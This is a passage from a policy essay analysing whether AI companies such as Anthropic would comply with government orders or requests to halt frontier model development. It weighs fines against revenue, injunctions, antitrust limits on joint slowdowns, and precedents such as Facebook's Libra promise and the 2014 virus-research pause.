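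Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain a halt without any penalty. Suppose A and B choose again every week, and each will halt until the other cheats, then continue development permanently. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first week and loses 1 in every later week, so it does better to halt if it cares more about all the later weeks together than about the first.

This reasoning fails if a few weeks of cheating could win the race outright. Companies that expect AI to improve itself have reason to fear this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement.

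The example also assumes that both companies prefer a joint halt to a race. In November, Amodei called a pause undesirable, so a joint halt might be worth only 1 to Anthropic. If both companies felt that way, a joint halt would be stable only with a penalty above 3. Evidence that a model is dangerous can therefore lower the penalty needed, by making executives value the halt more.

### An order to one company and an order to all

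Suppose the government orders only A to halt. B faces no penalty and continues. A now gets 0 by halting and 2 minus the penalty by continuing, so A has reason to comply only if the penalty is above 2. If A complies, its payoff drops from 2 to 0 while B's rises from 2 to 4.

If the order covers both companies, a penalty just above 1 can be enough, and each company's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A company could therefore sensibly fight the first order in court and lobby for the second. This is a more charitable explanation than Sacks's of why companies ask for regulation without stopping first, though a company that hoped the law would never come could do the same.

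The June order covered only Anthropic and threatened criminal penalties, which are much harder to ignore than a modest fine. A promise to halt is most valuable to a government when it orders only one company to stop, because that company has the most to gain from refusing. Companies also have the most reason to avoid making a promise that covers this case.

If a Chinese rival were close behind, an order to halt every American developer would still bind only one side. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that openly downloadable models, some of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months. A 90-day halt would use up about three quarters of that lead. A 30-day halt would leave most of it, so the payoff for a company that halted alone would be well above 0. Officials who want voluntary compliance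 should therefore ask for short halts and renew them if necessary.

### What a fine is worth

Anthropic published its accounts this autumn in order to sell shares, so real figures are available. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. By 31 October its revenue had grown to an annual rate of $81 billion, or about $222 million a day, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

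The largest fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, is 9 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at that later figure. If obeying an order would cost Anthropic more than that, paying the fine and carrying on would be cheaper. Based on third-quarter revenue, the threshold is 11 percent.

Lost revenue overstates a company's loss if stopping also cuts its costs, but Anthropic would not save much. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due in the year after 30 September, or about $194 million a day. Even if Anthropic's savings equaled a third of its lost revenue, the threshold would rise only to about 13.5 percent.

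An order to withdraw its newest models could easily cost Anthropic more than the bill's maximum fine. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At October's rate, those models would bring in about $178 million a day. Some customers would switch to older Claude models, as they could in June, but the fine alone would deter Anthropic only if it kept nearly nine tenths of that revenue. To match the whole amount at risk, the fine would have to be about nine times the bill's maximum.

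A halt to training is different because the company loses no revenue until months later, when the next model is late. A fine of $20 million a day would come to $1.8 billion over 90 days, which Anthropic earns in about eight days. The FRONTIER Act would cover training, but its maximum fine is half that.

A three-month delay would probably cost more than eight days' revenue, though the amount is hard to estimate. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, and delaying one month of such growth by three months would cost about $2.5 billion. The company's prospectus says its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

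In the two-company example, a company is only half as tempted to continue when the other halts. If that ratio held in practice, a $20 million fine could be enough to make Anthropic accept a halt costing up to 18 percent of its revenue, as long as it trusted its rivals to stop. Withdrawing its newest models could still cost far more.

### What the fine leaves out

Executives who did only this sum would be making a mistake, because a fine is rarely the only consequence of defying an order.

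A judge can order a company to stop by issuing an injunction. A company that ignores the injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose a daily fine and raise it until the company obeys, or jail the people responsible. So no company can ignore an injunction and treat the fines as a business expense.

Unlike a company's fine, which shareholders pay, criminal liability falls on individuals, so executives can go to prison. The prison terms in export-control law probably mattered more to Anthropic's leaders in June than the loss of revenue from Fable.

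Losing government contracts is a weaker threat than it sounds. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic risked in February was worth at most $200 million, less than a day of the company's revenue at October's rate. The indirect damage can be larger, because contractors and regulated businesses may avoid a supplier that is fighting the government. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue and hurt its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

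A company that refused a halt would also be more exposed to lawsuits if something went wrong. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Knowledge would be much easier to prove against a company that continued after a written warning from the Commerce Secretary. Damages after a major accident could be far larger than any daily fine. But executives may discount them heavily, because the accident may never happen and the company may not survive to pay.

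The effect on reputation is the hardest to estimate. Breaking a public promise would anger some staff, and skilled researchers can easily find other jobs. Customers would be divided. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year, Prothom Alo reports, and many would hate to lose a model suddenly. But they would also worry about relying on a supplier whose products the government might soon shut down.

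Anthropic's investors have limited power to prevent a halt. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Shareholders would find it very hard to remove Amodei, whether he obeyed a costly halt or refused one.

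Anthropic could also afford to stop. thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale. In 90 days without revenue, its spending commitments would use up about $17 billion of that, plus salaries and other costs. Losing ground to competitors would hurt it much more than these costs.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

A joint halt is better for both companies in the example, but American antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on one. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. Companies can face criminal charges, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

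Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pact to train fewer or weaker models as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing antitrust exemptions help only partly. The law firm cites a statute on joint research that reduces the damages participants face, but the statute is meant to help competitors do research together rather than agree to stop it.

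A safety motive is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that defended themselves by saying a race was unsafe would be making much the same argument.

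In September 2026, OpenAI asked members of Congress how far antitrust law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

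That seems to conflict with what Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September. He said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But the two positions are consistent if Lehane meant sharing safety information, which is much easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to build.

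The replies from Washington were mostly sceptical. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

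Others thought the companies did not need one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

Kanter and Woodward addressed the easier half of the question, whether AI companies may share safety warnings about their models. Regulators said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and these warnings are similar. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

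A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it also would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Companies planning a joint slowdown could use an existing procedure to ask the Justice Department to review their specific plan in advance and say whether it would sue. Approval would not stop private customers from suing, though it would probably discourage them.

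If the Commerce Secretary lawfully orders three companies to halt, each stops because the law requires it, and they need no agreement with one another. The order therefore penalises continuing and removes the legal risk of stopping together.

A request falls somewhere in between. A company that decides alone to grant one has made no agreement with its rivals. If the three companies meet first and decide together, they may have made an agreement, and an official's encouragement will not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that officials' approval alone could not give the companies immunity.

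Companies that want a joint halt should therefore each make their promise to the government and let it coordinate the timing. A company could promise to halt only if the government makes the same demand of named competitors. A private plaintiff might still claim that the companies made an agreement through the government, but a government order would be a much stronger defense against that claim than a request.

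### Facebook's promise on Libra

Facebook made a similar promise in 2019. That June it announced Libra, a digital currency that an association of companies in Geneva would run. Within weeks, House Democrats asked the company to stop work on it. Facebook kept working but promised not to launch without approval. In October, Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee that Facebook would not take part in a launch anywhere in the world until US regulators agreed.

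Facebook kept this promise. The association redesigned the currency, renamed it Diem, moved its main operations to the United States and found a California bank to issue it. No regulator had publicly ordered the project to stop, but in January 2022 the association's chief executive said that federal regulators had made clear it could not go ahead, and the association sold its assets to the bank.

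Keeping the promise was expensive for Facebook because it halted alone and its rivals took the market. Issuers of similar digital dollars had about $5 billion in circulation at the start of 2020 and well over $100 billion two years later.

Breaking the promise would have been worse for Facebook than keeping it, because Facebook needed banks and payment companies to run a currency, and regulators had power over all of them. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe left the association in October 2019, days after two senators warned them to expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business. By the time Zuckerberg testified, Facebook would have had few useful partners for an unapproved launch.

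AI developers depend on partners too. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, all of which do a lot of other business that Washington can affect. Officials who could not legally stop a training run might still persuade a cloud provider to stop hosting it. This would work less well against Google or xAI, which run their own data centres.

But Facebook's promise covered only a launch, and a currency that nobody uses is worthless, whereas an AI model is valuable to its developer even if no customer ever sees it. The Libra case is good evidence that a company will hold back a product when it needs regulators' goodwill to sell it, but weak evidence that a company would stop training a model. Facebook itself refused to stop developing Libra when lawmakers asked.

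### The 2014 pause on virus research

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, including those with private funding.

Publicly funded scientists had reason to comply with the pause because they needed future grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, halted about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for funding such experiments.

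The request to private researchers came with no penalty and no inspections. The government does not appear to have published how many private projects existed or stopped, so nobody can say whether the request worked. Whether it did probably mattered little, because most of the leading laboratories in this field relied on public money.

The boundaries of the pause also caused trouble. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance ran with a laboratory in Wuhan, but it required EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Even with funding as leverage, NIH depended on the researchers to tell it when they had reached the limit.

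An earlier pause was more voluntary and went better. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers from several countries agreed to stop experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days and waited about a year. They were few enough to know each other, and each could see from published papers whether the others had kept to the agreement. They risked little more than a delay in publishing, while a frontier developer that paused would risk its main source of income.

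The government's leverage over AI developers is much closer to its leverage over privately funded virologists than over publicly funded ones. Federal agencies buy AI models, but those sales are a small part of the companies' revenue, and the companies pay for their own training runs. A letter asking for a 90-day halt would lack the threat of lost funding that made the 2014 pause work for publicly funded scientists. The government would need a different threat, such as an export order, a credible lawsuit or pressure on the companies that supply the developers' chips.
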